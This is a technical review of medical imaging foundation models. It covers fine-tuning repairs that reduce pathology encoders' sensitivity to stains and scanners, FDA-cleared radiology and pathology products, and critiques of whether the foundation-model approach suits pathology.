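Filiot and colleagues, from the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten encoders. The PathoROB index improved for every encoder, and the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The effect was especially clear for Phikon-v2 on Camelyon. Before fine-tuning, its embeddings formed clusters that partly matched the hospitals and did not match the diagnosis. Afterwards, the clusters largely matched the diagnosis and hardly matched the hospitals. None of the slides used for fine-tuning came from these hospitals.

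Average performance on other tasks also rose, which matters because an encoder could become robust simply by discarding information. Across 63 whole-slide tasks, the average score rose from 54.9% to 56.6%, and all ten encoders improved. For predictions of gene activity from tissue, the average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The paper's headline figure, a 43% increase in performance, is much larger because it is based on the encoders' ranks in a table of 20 models.

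Waiv released two of the repaired encoders, so other researchers can test them. As of September 2026, however, other researchers could not repeat the repair because the paper did not describe the training data, the training objective or which weights the team had changed.

In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presented an open alternative called SPECTRA. It trains LoRA matrices, amounting to less than 5% of the encoder's weights, on a public dataset called PLISM and needs no diagnostic labels. PLISM contains neighbouring sections of the same tissue samples, stained in 13 ways and each scanned on seven scanners, which gives 91 slides with 16,278 matching locations. SPECTRA trains on 50 of the 91 combinations of stain and scanner, and the other 41 are reserved for testing.

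The training objective is a contrastive loss, which trains an encoder to place matching items close together and other items further apart. Each training step selects two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations in the tissue. It compares the embedding of a tile from the first combination with the embeddings of all 900 tiles from the second, only one of which shows the same location. The loss is small when the matching tile's embedding is much more similar to the first tile's embedding than the other 899 are. If all 900 were equally similar, the correct tile would get a probability of 1/900, and the basic form of the loss would be ln 900, or about 6.8. As the probability approaches 1, the loss approaches 0.

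All 900 candidates have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so the encoder can't identify the match by colour or sharpness alone and has to rely on the tissue. SPECTRA's full loss applies this comparison to two summaries of each tile. It also changes the weight of candidates that probably show the same type of tissue, but this change made little difference to the index.

SPECTRA raised the average PathoROB index of all seven encoders its developers tried, by between 0.048 and 0.366. Both teams repaired the following five:

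| Encoder | Filiot and colleagues, before | After | SPECTRA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.470 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.757 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.759 | 0.908 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.800 | 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.909 |

The two methods gave very similar results, and four of the five encoders ended up slightly above 0.9. An encoder that starts weak can therefore catch up with much stronger ones after brief extra training. SPECTRA's best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 training steps.

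Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, also trained small added matrices, using a variant of LoRA. They trained them on heavily altered images and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the embeddings.

### What could be wrong with the repairs

SPECTRA used PathoROB to choose which saved version of each encoder to keep, so its PathoROB scores are somewhat inflated. This is unlikely to explain a gain as large as Phikon-v2's 0.366, but it could matter more for Virchow2's 0.048. A separate test on stains and scanners absent from the fine-tuning also supports the improvement. Across scanners, SPECTRA's encoders found the matching tile among 256 candidates at least 99.1% of the time, up from 75.2–97.8% before fine-tuning. Across stains, the range rose from 56.0–83.0% to 88.3–93.1%. However, the tissue locations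 in this test had appeared in the fine-tuning.

Both repairs made calibration worse for some encoders. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the tiles it gives an 80% probability of tumour contain tumour. Average calibration error rose for four of SPECTRA's seven encoders and for five of the ten that Filiot and colleagues repaired.

SPECTRA's encoders also scored lower in 20 of 21 comparisons on one set of tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, by an average of 5.0 percentage points in those 20. In that archive, each code for a slide's source refers to one institution and one type of cancer, so recognising the institution can help a classifier guess the cancer. Losing this shortcut would lower the score without making the encoder less useful. But the fine-tuning may also have removed real biological information, and SPECTRA's developers say they can't determine from their experiments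 which happened.

### From a better index to a better diagnosis

These repairs are good evidence that fine-tuning pathology encoders can work, contrary to Tizhoosh's claim. They also avoid the usual shortage of labels, because SPECTRA learns from matched scans and Filiot and colleagues describe their method as label-free. But a developer makes these repairs once for everyone, so they don't show that a hospital can easily fine-tune an encoder for its own task.

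Both teams also used frozen encoders for their main tests. Traces of the hospital might return if a laboratory fine-tuned a repaired encoder further on its own slides, but neither team tested this.

Neither team measured diagnostic accuracy in patients. Their robustness scores describe which tiles lie close together, but a hospital needs to know how many cancers a system would miss. Calibration also matters. The SPECTRA paper cites a study in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. The AUROC stayed largely stable, but the probabilities shifted. If a slide scores 0.52 on one hospital's scanner and 0.47 on another's, a system with a cutoff of 0.50 will flag the patient only at the first hospital.

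A more direct test would train one classifier on the original encoder and another on the repaired version, using slides from the same hospitals. Researchers would fix both cutoffs, run the two systems on consecutive patients at a hospital that had supplied no data, and compare missed cancers and false alarms. For prostate cancer, a useful third system would be GleasonAI, which was trained end to end and stayed accurate on old biopsies.

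## Which foundation models have reached patient care, and for what uses?

Doctors already use products built on foundation models, mostly to flag urgent findings on CT scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared each of these products for a fixed set of uses, even if the underlying model has broader abilities. Pathology is further behind, although at least one company now sends doctors predictions made with a pathology foundation model.

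### What the FDA clears

The FDA authorises a product for an intended use, which specifies what the product does, for which patients and images, and how doctors may use the result. The authorisation doesn't cover everything the underlying model can do. If a company's model can recognise 200 conditions on a CT scan but the company has validated it for only 11, the company can sell a product for those 11. Adding a twelfth requires test results for that condition and usually another application.

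Most AI products reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for products with no close equivalent. A breakthrough device designation gives a company faster and closer help from the FDA during development, but does not allow the company to sell the product for patient care.

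Limiting each product to an intended use, which its maker has tested, avoids the validation problem that Moor and colleagues foresaw for generalist models. But it also removes much of the flexibility that made their forecast exciting.

### From rib fractures to eleven findings

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that named Aidoc's CARE1 as the only foundation-model product with FDA clearance as of 2025. In December 2024, the FDA cleared software built on CARE1 that flags suspected rib fractures, rather than CARE1 itself. Aidoc describes the software as a new version of an existing tool. The company says foundation models cut development "from years to weeks", but its announcement gives no figures on labels or accuracy to support this.

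Aidoc's later products check for more conditions. According to the summary accompanying the FDA's (2026) clearance letter of 7 January, CARE Multi-triage CT Body analyses adults' CT scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis for 11 findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the liver or spleen. It notifies a specialist of each suspected finding, on average within 45 seconds. The notification includes a low-quality preview marked as not for diagnosis, so the specialist still has to read the full scan.

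Aidoc made this product by fine-tuning a foundation model on labelled images and then locking it. Fine-tuning therefore worked well enough for a commercial product, at least in radiology. But it required labels, and hospitals can't make the product detect a new finding by describing one.

Aidoc also had to validate each finding separately. It used 280 scans per finding, about half of them positive, from six US sites. Many scans counted toward more than one finding, so the test used 1,769 in total. Three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. The target was an AUROC above 0.95, and the lowest score was 0.974, for small bowel obstruction. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0% to 99.3% and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%.

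These are excellent scores, but urgent findings are much rarer in practice than in the test. If 20 of every 1,000 scans showed appendicitis, the software would flag nearly all 20 at its published sensitivity of 97.9%. At its published specificity of 97.8%, it would also flag about 22 scans without appendicitis, so about half of its appendicitis alerts would be wrong.

Checking for more findings produces more false alarms. If errors on the 11 findings were independent, about 24% of scans with none of the findings would trigger at least one alert. The true share is probably lower, because several false alarms may occur on the same difficult scan. Aidoc also validated stricter cutoffs. At the strictest, the same calculation gives about 3.5%, but sensitivity falls to 87.7–96.6%, depending on the finding.

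### How many products are there?

Nobody has an official count of the foundation models used in patient care. The FDA says its public list of AI devices is not comprehensive, and in July 2025 it said only that it would explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models.

The FDA had cleared more than 1,500 AI devices by 1 May 2026. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), an unofficial count by the consultancy Innolitics, linked 14 of them to foundation models. Only two of the FDA's summaries used the term "foundation model", and both were for Aidoc products. Four others mentioned a transformer or self-supervised learning. For the remaining eight, Innolitics relied on clues such as press releases, research papers and the number of findings a product covers.

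The count of 14 probably has errors in both directions. It includes Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021, before Paige developed Virchow. It omits Aidoc's 2025 tool for aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), which the FDA's January 2026 summary describes as fine-tuned from a foundation model.

Innolitics argues that companies choose familiar terms such as "deep learning" to make a new product look equivalent to an older one. This is plausible, since 510(k) clearance depends on that similarity, but Innolitics sells help with FDA applications and so benefits if the wording seems important.

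A newer product goes slightly beyond triage. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance for Chest XRay, which detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and marks where they are, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that these abnormalities include lung nodules and pneumothorax.

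Software that drafts whole radiology reports would come closer to what Moor and colleagues predicted. In 2026, the FDA gave breakthrough designations to two such products, Aidoc's First Read for chest X-rays and software from Harrison.ai. Neither Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) nor *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports an FDA clearance.

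The following table lists the main products with a documented link to a foundation model:

| Product | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc, rib fractures | Flags suspected fractures | Cleared December 2024 |
| Aidoc, aortic dissection | Flags suspected dissection on CT | Cleared May 2025 |
| Aidoc, CT Body | Flags 11 findings | Cleared January 2026 |
| Aidoc, second multi-finding CT tool | Flags four findings, including pneumothorax | Cleared February 2026 |
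| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Detects and marks abnormalities | Cleared September 2026 |
| Harrison.ai report software | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |
| Paige PanCancer Detect | Finds suspected cancer in many tissues | Breakthrough designation; research use only as of April 2025 |
| Paige Predict | Predicts biomarkers from slides | In use with Tempus's laboratory reports |

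It is unclear whether some other products use foundation models. In November 2026, a2z Radiology announced its third FDA clearance for flagging findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). Innolitics reports that the founders call an earlier a2z product a "generalist system", while the FDA's summary of it mentions only deep learning.

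A hospital may still be unable to afford a product that has been cleared. Medicare, the US public insurance programme, was due to begin paying hospitals extra for eligible inpatient use of Aidoc's CT Body on 1 October 2026. The arrangement lasts three years, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

### Pathology products

The FDA granted De Novo authorisation to Paige Prostate, which helps pathologists find cancer in prostate biopsies. Paige later released a detector, developed from Virchow, that covers more than 17 tissue types, according to Imaging Technology News' *Paige Unveils Game-Changing AI* (2024). pharmaphorum's *Paige's cancer detection AI gets FDA breakthrough status* reports that Paige's PanCancer Detect software received a breakthrough designation in 2025, but that laboratories could still use it only for research.

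PathAI's recent FDA clearance is for AISight Dx, software for viewing slides, not for the company's foundation model, PLUTO.

ArteraAI Prostate is harder to classify. It analyses biopsy slides to estimate a patient's 10-year risk of prostate cancer spreading to distant organs, among other outcomes, according to CAP Today's *ArteraAI Prostate gets breakthrough device designation* (2025). The FDA granted it De Novo authorisation in July 2025 and mentions self-supervised learning in its summary, but that training method alone doesn't make it a foundation model.

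Paige Predict is a clearer example of a pathology foundation model in patient care. Tempus, a company that sequences tumours and now owns Paige, uses it when a sample contains too little tissue for sequencing. The software uses an ordinary stained slide to estimate the likelihood of 123 biomarkers and molecular pathways in 16 types of cancer. Tempus sends the results to the patient's doctor with the clinical report, and they can help the doctor decide which test to try on the remaining tissue.

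Tempus set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 for each biomarker in *Paige Predict* (2026), far below the 0.95 that Aidoc had to exceed. At 0.70, when a slide with the biomarker is compared with one without it, the one without it scores higher 30% of the time. That may be good enough for choosing the next test when the alternative is no information, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a drug.

### Predicting EGFR mutations in lung cancer

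Some lung cancers carry mutations in the EGFR gene, and patients may benefit from drugs that target these mutations. Sequencing finds the mutations most reliably but can take weeks. A rapid genetic test is less accurate and uses tissue that sequencing may need.

Gabriele Campanella and colleagues developed an alternative that uses only the stained slide, described in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They assembled 8,461 slides of lung adenocarcinoma from several countries and fine-tuned an open-source pathology foundation model to predict EGFR mutations. The average AUROC was 0.847 in internal validation and 0.870 on slides from other centres. The higher external score may simply reflect a different mix of samples, but performance clearly didn't fall sharply outside the centre that trained the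 model.

The team then ran a silent trial, in which the model analysed new patients' slides as they arrived but its predictions did not affect care. This is a harder test than a retrospective benchmark because researchers can't select convenient cases after seeing the results. The model's AUROC was 0.890. The trial covered only samples from primary tumours, so it doesn't show how well the model would do on metastases in routine use.

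In the proposed workflow, patients with a very high or very low score from the model could skip the rapid genetic test, while those with intermediate scores would still have it. Sequencing would still provide the definitive result. The team calculated that this could reduce rapid tests by up to 43% while matching the performance of current practice. Each skipped test would also save tissue.

These savings are an estimate, because doctors didn't act on the predictions during the trial. A trial in which they did would also need to check whether patients got the right treatment sooner. Still, the study is strong evidence that fine-tuning a pathology encoder can produce something clinically useful, given thousands of labelled slides. (The tool's name, EAGLE, also belongs to an unrelated method for analysing slides.)

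### The encoder as a shared layer

Andy Beck, chief executive of PathAI, argues in The Pathologist that a foundation model is a layer in a larger product, "not the product itself". The rest of the product includes small task models and the software that shows pathologists the results. Beck says the older approach often required hundreds of thousands of labelled regions for each new tool. When PathAI switched to a newer encoder, performance across a varied set of tasks rose by more than 10% in relative terms.

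Beck has a commercial interest in this approach. PathAI sells such software, and Roche has agreed to buy the company for $750 million up front and up to $300 million more. Still, Beck's description fits existing products and is much more modest than the claims of universality in some paper titles. Beck also expects varied training data to make encoders less sensitive to scanners and stains, but the PathoROB results only partly support this.

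### Chat models in the clinic

Doctors also use general-purpose chat models not designed as medical products. In a February 2024 survey of 1,006 British general practitioners by Charlotte Blease and colleagues, 20% said they used such tools in their practice. Of those, 29% used them to write documentation after appointments and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses. The share of GPs using these tools is probably much higher now.

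There is little evidence from routine care. Yi and colleagues cite a review of ten studies in which language models turned radiology findings into structured reports. None of the studies took place in a real clinical workflow. In another review of nine studies on report writing, none had tested its model on external data.

Whether a chat model needs FDA authorisation also depends on its intended use. A company can generally offer a chatbot for everyday questions without authorisation, even if some doctors ask it about patients. But it generally needs authorisation to sell the same model as software for diagnosing disease from X-rays.

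The FDA is still working out how to test products that can answer almost any question. It had not set out a comprehensive approach to generative AI until August 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA's discussion paper proposes combining benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA would evaluate the finished product as users encounter it, "not the foundation model standing alone".

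Under the proposal, risk would depend on how much the software does on its own and how serious an error's consequences could be. A chatbot that explains a normal test result would be near the low end of both scales, while one that changes a drug dose by itself would be near the high end. The FDA (2026) published these ideas for consultation rather than as rules, and accepted comments until 19 October.

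### What is holding products back?

The FDA cleared Aidoc's CT Body 16 weeks after the application date of 17 September 2025, which is not especially slow. Aidoc had an advantage because it could compare the new product with one of its own. A truly new kind of product would probably take longer.

Validation is a harder problem, because pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed to build a product but not the number needed to test it. At 280 scans per finding, testing a product for 200 findings would take 56,000 judgements about whether a scan shows a particular finding, each made by three radiologists if Aidoc's method were the standard. For a disease that appears on one scan in 10,000, a company would have to search about 1.4 million scans to find 140 positive cases.

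Pathology also has an equipment problem. Radiology departments already work with digital images, while many pathology laboratories still read glass slides under a microscope and would have to buy scanners first. They may also need a particular scanner. The FDA's original 2021 authorisation of Paige Prostate, for example, covered only slides scanned with the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner.

An accurate product can also fail to help if it fits poorly into clinical workflow. Yi and colleagues cite a review of 38 studies of AI triage in radiology. Systems that reordered the radiologist's reading queue cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for systems that only sent notifications. Aidoc's CT Body sends notifications and does not move any case down the queue, which makes it safer if the software misses something but may also limit the time saved.

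In *Foundation models for radiology* (de Almeida, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025), members of the AI for Health Imaging network, which connects five large EU-funded projects, argue that foundation models may perform well on today's data but are "only part of the solution" for lasting clinical use. Scanners, patients and disease patterns change, so hospitals need to keep checking and updating their models. The network wants many institutions to share this work without pooling all their patient data, and cites existing projects in Sweden and Germany.

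De Almeida and colleagues also observe that similar problems have kept most older, task-specific models out of the clinic, which suggests that much of the delay is not specific to foundation models. But the models' performance is also part of the problem. In one analysis cited by the network, RETFound, the eye model, had no advantage over models pretrained on everyday photographs when researchers tested it on an Asian population.

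For narrow products, validation and workflow probably account for more of the gap than the models do, since Aidoc's fine-tuned software already meets a demanding accuracy target. The models are a much bigger obstacle to a general assistant that takes on new diagnostic tasks without training. In Nouyed and colleagues' zero-shot test, GPT-5.2 missed diseased eyes, and neither faster regulation nor better scanners would have prevented those errors.

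## Does the shortfall come from the paradigm or from current models?

No medical model can yet reliably perform new diagnostic tasks without being trained for them. Developers may not have built a good enough model, or the foundation-model approach may suit medicine poorly. Tizhoosh argues for the second explanation in pathology. The April 2026 version of his critique, which first appeared in October 2025, attributes the failures to "deeper conceptual mismatches" rather than to poor tuning.

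Even so, Tizhoosh expects foundation models to succeed eventually. He calls the current ones "the first draft" and thinks that models designed for tissue could become trusted diagnostic tools. Those models would still learn from broad data and serve many tasks, so they would meet the 2021 definition. He therefore objects more to the use of methods developed for ordinary photographs than to pretraining itself. He also now concedes that current models can in principle be fine-tuned, which softens his claim that fine-tuning does not work.

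### Can one embedding hold enough?

His most mathematical argument comes from research on search engines. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied systems that turn each document and each query into a single embedding and return the k documents most similar to the query. They asked how long the embeddings must be for every possible group of k documents to be the answer to some query. They also required a safety margin, so that every document in the group scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. For n documents, the number of entries d must satisfy

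d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k documents.

The proof is short. If two queries return different groups, each favours some document that the other ranks lower. Because of the margin, the two query embeddings must then be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can't be more groups than that. (Tizhoosh describes a different proof, based on a property of matrices called sign rank, but the current version of the paper uses this argument.)

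With γ = 0.1, the minimum lengths are:

| Documents in the archive | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |

Virchow2's 1,280 numbers satisfy this bound for groups of up to about 340 slides in an archive of a million, but the bound is only a minimum and the real requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues also let an optimiser adjust the embeddings directly to fit every query, which no real encoder can do. Even then, covering every pair of 100 documents took more than 18 numbers, while the formula gives 4. Extrapolating from small experiments, they estimated that embeddings of 1,024 numbers would stop covering every pair at about 4 million documents. Their fitted curve gives about 7.8 million for 1,280 numbers.

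The 4 million is the archive size beyond which some pairs of documents become impossible to return, but Tizhoosh presents it as a limit on how many documents a system can retrieve. A search of a larger archive might still return most pairs. The bound in the paper also grows exponentially with the embedding's length, whereas Tizhoosh writes that the number of patterns an embedding can represent grows only polynomially. With γ = 0.1, each number added to the embedding multiplies the bound by 11.

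A classifier needs to return far fewer groups of slides than the theorem covers, because the theorem includes arbitrary groups, such as slides 7, 512 and 90,000, that nobody would ask for. If a hospital wants to sort its slides into 1,280 diagnoses, an encoder could in principle reserve one entry for each diagnosis and set it to 1 for matching slides and 0 for all others. A query for any diagnosis would then score 1 on the right slides and 0 on the rest, however many slides the archive held. The theorem applies more naturally to open-ended search, in which a pathologist might combine a tumour grade with inflammation, a growth pattern and the absence of dead tissue.

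Even in text search, models often fail for reasons other than embedding length. In Weller and colleagues' LIMIT dataset, 50,000 short texts list things that people like, and each of 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Two texts answer each query. The single-embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct texts among their top 100 results. On a version with only 46 texts, the best of them found less than 60% of the correct texts in its top two results, although embeddings of 12 numbers are long enough for that version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 texts and all the queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly.

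*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) supports the view that learning is the obstacle. Its single-embedding models did much worse than the geometry of their embeddings allows. On the BRIGHT search benchmark, two fine-tuned models found more than 95% of the correct documents for the queries used in training, but did not generalise to new queries. Longer embeddings may not be necessary, but further training of the same design did not solve the problem.

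Most pathology systems keep an embedding for every tile of a slide until the task is known, and an aggregator then combines them. The theorem does not cover systems that keep several embeddings per document, which can be far more powerful. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs search problems that require exponentially long embeddings when each document has only one, but only a polynomial amount of storage when each has several. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) also proves an advantage, and notes that Weller's team had suggested one without proving it.

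The limit is more relevant to TITAN and PRISM, which compress a whole slide into one embedding before anyone has chosen a task. But this compression can't explain the low tissue-search scores that critics cite, because those scores came from the Yottixel search engine, which compares slides tile by tile. In the 2026 comparison from Tizhoosh's own laboratory, TITAN even did slightly better than Yottixel did using all the tile embeddings from CONCH v1.5, the encoder TITAN builds on.

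Tizhoosh now describes this argument as "a boundary condition rather than a complete explanation", but his abstract still includes the claim that dense embeddings "cannot represent the combinatorial richness of tissue".

### Does No Free Lunch rule out a universal model?

Another objection is that no model can be good at everything, which the No Free Lunch theorem seems to prove. David Wolpert showed in 1996 that every learning method is right on exactly half of the examples it has not seen, when averaged over all possible yes-or-no labelling problems.

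Suppose a trained network has to label two new tiles and predicts tumour for both. In reality, both tiles could be tumour, only the first, only the second, or neither. Across these four cases, the network gets two, one, one and zero tiles right, an average of one out of two. Any other prediction also averages one. This result depends on treating all four cases as equally likely, whatever the tiles look like.

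If that were true of tissue, a tile full of crowded, misshapen nuclei would be as likely to be healthy as malignant. Pathologists would do no better than chance, and neither would GleasonAI, the network trained only to grade prostate cancer. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a specialised model to a general one.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) conclude that real problems share enough structure for one type of model to learn many of them. The Kolmogorov complexity of a set of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. At most one in 512 strings of zeros and ones of a given length can be produced by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string, so a randomly chosen set of labels almost never follows a rule that a model could learn. Real labels do follow such rules. When the team converted tables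 of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, networks designed for pictures could still compress the labels.

Another version of the theorem shows that every learning method fails on some task where another method succeeds, but it doesn't imply that such a task occurs in pathology.

The reply from Goldblum and colleagues also has a gap, because it concerns learning methods that can train afresh on every problem, and a frozen encoder cannot. If pretraining made the encoder insensitive to small changes in colour, it will work better with a new scanner but worse for a diagnosis that depends on a faint stain. Perhaps no single fixed embedding is ideal for both. This conflict is a better argument against universality than the theorem is, and it supports adapting the encoder. LoRA's results on dividing cells suggest that a small adjustment can be enough.

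Tizhoosh also worries that a universal model for tissue would be so large that it violates Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. But a large model can be made smaller. LitePath kept nearly all of Virchow2's accuracy with 28 times fewer weights.

### Do models inherit errors from pretraining?

In *From Pretraining to Pathology*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks on ImageNet-1K, a set of labelled photographs, after corrupting up to 30% of the labels. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on lymph node tiles, skin images and chest X-rays. According to Tizhoosh, corrupting even 5% of the labels made the networks consistently less robust on these medical images. Their accuracy on images like those used in pretraining could remain high, so a developer might not notice the damage.

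The team traced the problem to how the embedding values are distributed, using two statistics. Skewness measures how lopsided a set of values is, and kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values. If one entry of an embedding is 1 for a single tile and 0 for 99 others, its skewness is 10 and its kurtosis is 100. If the entry is 1 for half the tiles and 0 for the rest, its skewness is 0 and its kurtosis is about −2. An entry with high skewness and kurtosis may be responding to a rare pattern.

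Skewness and kurtosis both fell as Sun and colleagues added label errors. On the lymph node tiles, Tizhoosh reports that average skewness dropped from 6.00 to 3.61 and average kurtosis from 110 to 57 when 30% of the labels were wrong. This is consistent with the idea that noisy pretraining weakens an encoder's response to unusual tissue, though a fold in the tissue or a pen mark could also produce a rare extreme value.

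This may not apply to pathology encoders such as UNI and Virchow2, which learned without labels. Among the models in the 27 papers that Xiong and colleagues reviewed, only CHIEF used supervised pretraining, and only for its aggregator, which learned from the part of the body each slide came from. Sun and colleagues corrupted ImageNet's labels, and an earlier study by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) also used supervised pretraining, on ImageNet-1K and a collection of captioned images. Neither study establishes that a model pretrained without labels suffers in the same way.

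Pretraining without labels may even protect against labelling errors. *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels* (Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) examined its benefits when the labels for the later medical task are unreliable.

Image-text models are more exposed to errors in their training data, because a wrong caption acts much like a wrong label. PLIP learned largely from Twitter posts. In *From Pretraining to Pathology*, Sun and colleagues made PLIP models more robust by adding two terms to the training loss for new tasks, to restore skewness and kurtosis. The encoder stayed unchanged, so it had apparently kept the useful information. But nobody has trained a version of PLIP on perfect captions, so the improvement does not prove that bad captions caused the weakness. The mechanism is also in dispute. *Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained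 Models for Robust Downstream Tasks* argues that noise changes the directions of features as well as their strength.

The term for this problem, "catastrophic inheritance", originally covered more than wrong labels. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) defines it as harm that a model carries over from biased pretraining data into later tasks. By that definition, pathology encoders do inherit harmful traces of each hospital's stains and scanners. SPECTRA greatly reduced those traces with brief extra training, so this kind of inheritance is at least partly reversible.

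Tizhoosh concludes that researchers should give up "the crutch of 'ImageNet pretraining'" and train pathology models from scratch. UNI, Virchow2 and most other recent encoders are already pretrained on tissue images, so this advice applies mainly to older practice.

### Many tissues in one tile

Self-supervised methods for photographs often work best when each picture has one main subject. DINOv2, for example, trains an encoder to match different crops of an image. Two crops of a dog photograph probably both show parts of the dog, so the encoder learns what those parts have in common. But a tissue tile might have tumour on the left and fat on the right, and training on one crop from each side would push the embeddings of tumour and fat together. Juodelyte draws a similar contrast between natural and medical images in a 2025 thesis on transfer learning.

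The objection does not apply to DINOv2's other main task, predicting hidden patches, which works however many kinds of tissue the tile contains. Some developers have also designed tasks for pathology. Xiong and colleagues describe PathoDuet, which learns to relate a small crop to its position in a larger view and to relate tissue with different stains, but they agree with Tizhoosh that most developers have borrowed methods from photography with little change.

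The frozen encoder H-Optimus-0 found dividing cells almost as well as a fully fine-tuned network. It should have done poorly if crop matching had erased the differences within a tile, so any such loss can't be severe for this task.

Small tiles contain mixed content less often, but they also show less of the surrounding tissue. At 20× magnification, each pixel covers about half a micrometre, so a tile 224 pixels wide shows 112 micrometres of tissue, or several dozen cells. A pathologist using a 10× objective typically sees a circle about 2 millimetres wide, with roughly 250 times the area. The tile can show whether nuclei look abnormal, but it may not show whether a gland's whole outline is intact. Tizhoosh therefore argues that the usual tiles may be too small.

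Developers have tried a wide range of sizes. The pixel counts and magnifications below come from Xiong and colleagues, and the widths are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Magnification | Image width in pixels | Approximate width of tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 20× | 224 | 0.11 mm |
| UNI | 20× | 256 and 512 | 0.13 and 0.26 mm |
| Virchow2G, a larger Virchow2 | 5× to 40× | 224 | 0.06 to 0.45 mm |
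| MUSK | 10× to 40× | 384 | 0.10 to 0.38 mm |
| HIPT | 20× | 256 and 4,096 | 0.13 and 2.0 mm |
| TITAN | 20× | 8,192 | 4.1 mm |

HIPT, from 2022, and TITAN both cover areas at least as wide as the view through a 10× objective. TITAN receives such an area as a 16 by 16 grid of embeddings from CONCH v1.5, each summarising a tile 512 pixels wide, instead of processing all the pixels together. It can therefore learn how tiles relate to one another, but it can't recover anything that CONCH v1.5 left out of the embeddings.

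The evidence that this wider view helps is mixed. In Neidlinger and colleagues' benchmark, an aggregator that relates tiles to one another did barely better than one that ignores their positions. *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* found that models with pretrained aggregators did best on two benchmarks, but the models' developers caution that they used one data split and ran each model only once. Xiong and colleagues note that CHIEF's pretrained aggregator sometimes did worse than a linear probe on the tile embeddings. They suggest it may be too small, at 1.2 million weights, or that what it learned about each part of the body may conflict with more general features.

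Addressing one of the two objections can also make the other worse. Larger tiles preserve more of the tissue's architecture but are more likely to mix several tissues in one image, which makes matching crops less suitable as a training objective. A developer who enlarges the tiles may therefore need to change the objective too. Both changes are compatible with training one broad model for many tasks.

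### Fewer captions than CLIP

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and no pathology model has come close:

| Model | Text used in training | CLIP's total divided by the model's |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 1.17 million image-text pairs | 340 |
| MUSK | About 1 million pairs | 400 |
| TITAN | 423,122 captioned regions and 182,862 slides with reports | 660 |
| PLIP | 208,414 pairs | 1,900 |
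| PRISM | 195,000 reports covering 587,196 slides | 2,100 |
| KEEP | 143,000 pairs and a medical knowledge graph | 2,800 |

Tizhoosh is right that pathology lacks the data to train a model as CLIP's developers did. But CheXzero did well on chest X-rays with only 377,110 image-report pairs, about a thousandth of CLIP's total. It had the advantages of starting from CLIP's weights and handling only one type of image. A similarly narrow model for prostate biopsies might also manage with modest data, but a model covering every tissue and rare disease probably needs much more.

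The quality of the data matters as well as the quantity. KEEP's developers used a knowledge graph, a structured record of how diseases relate to one another, to clean pairs from two larger collections. Hospitals hold large archives of pathology reports, but developers often can't access them. Xiong and colleagues say few institutions could assemble a million slides alone. They suggest training across hospitals without pooling their data, although this takes considerably more computing power.

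Image-only encoders are trained on plenty of tiles, but the tiles are less varied than the totals suggest. Prov-GigaPath was trained on 1.38 billion tiles from 171,189 slides, or about 8,100 per slide. Tiles from one slide share the same patient, stain and scanner, so an encoder may learn less from another thousand of them than from a few tiles from a new hospital.

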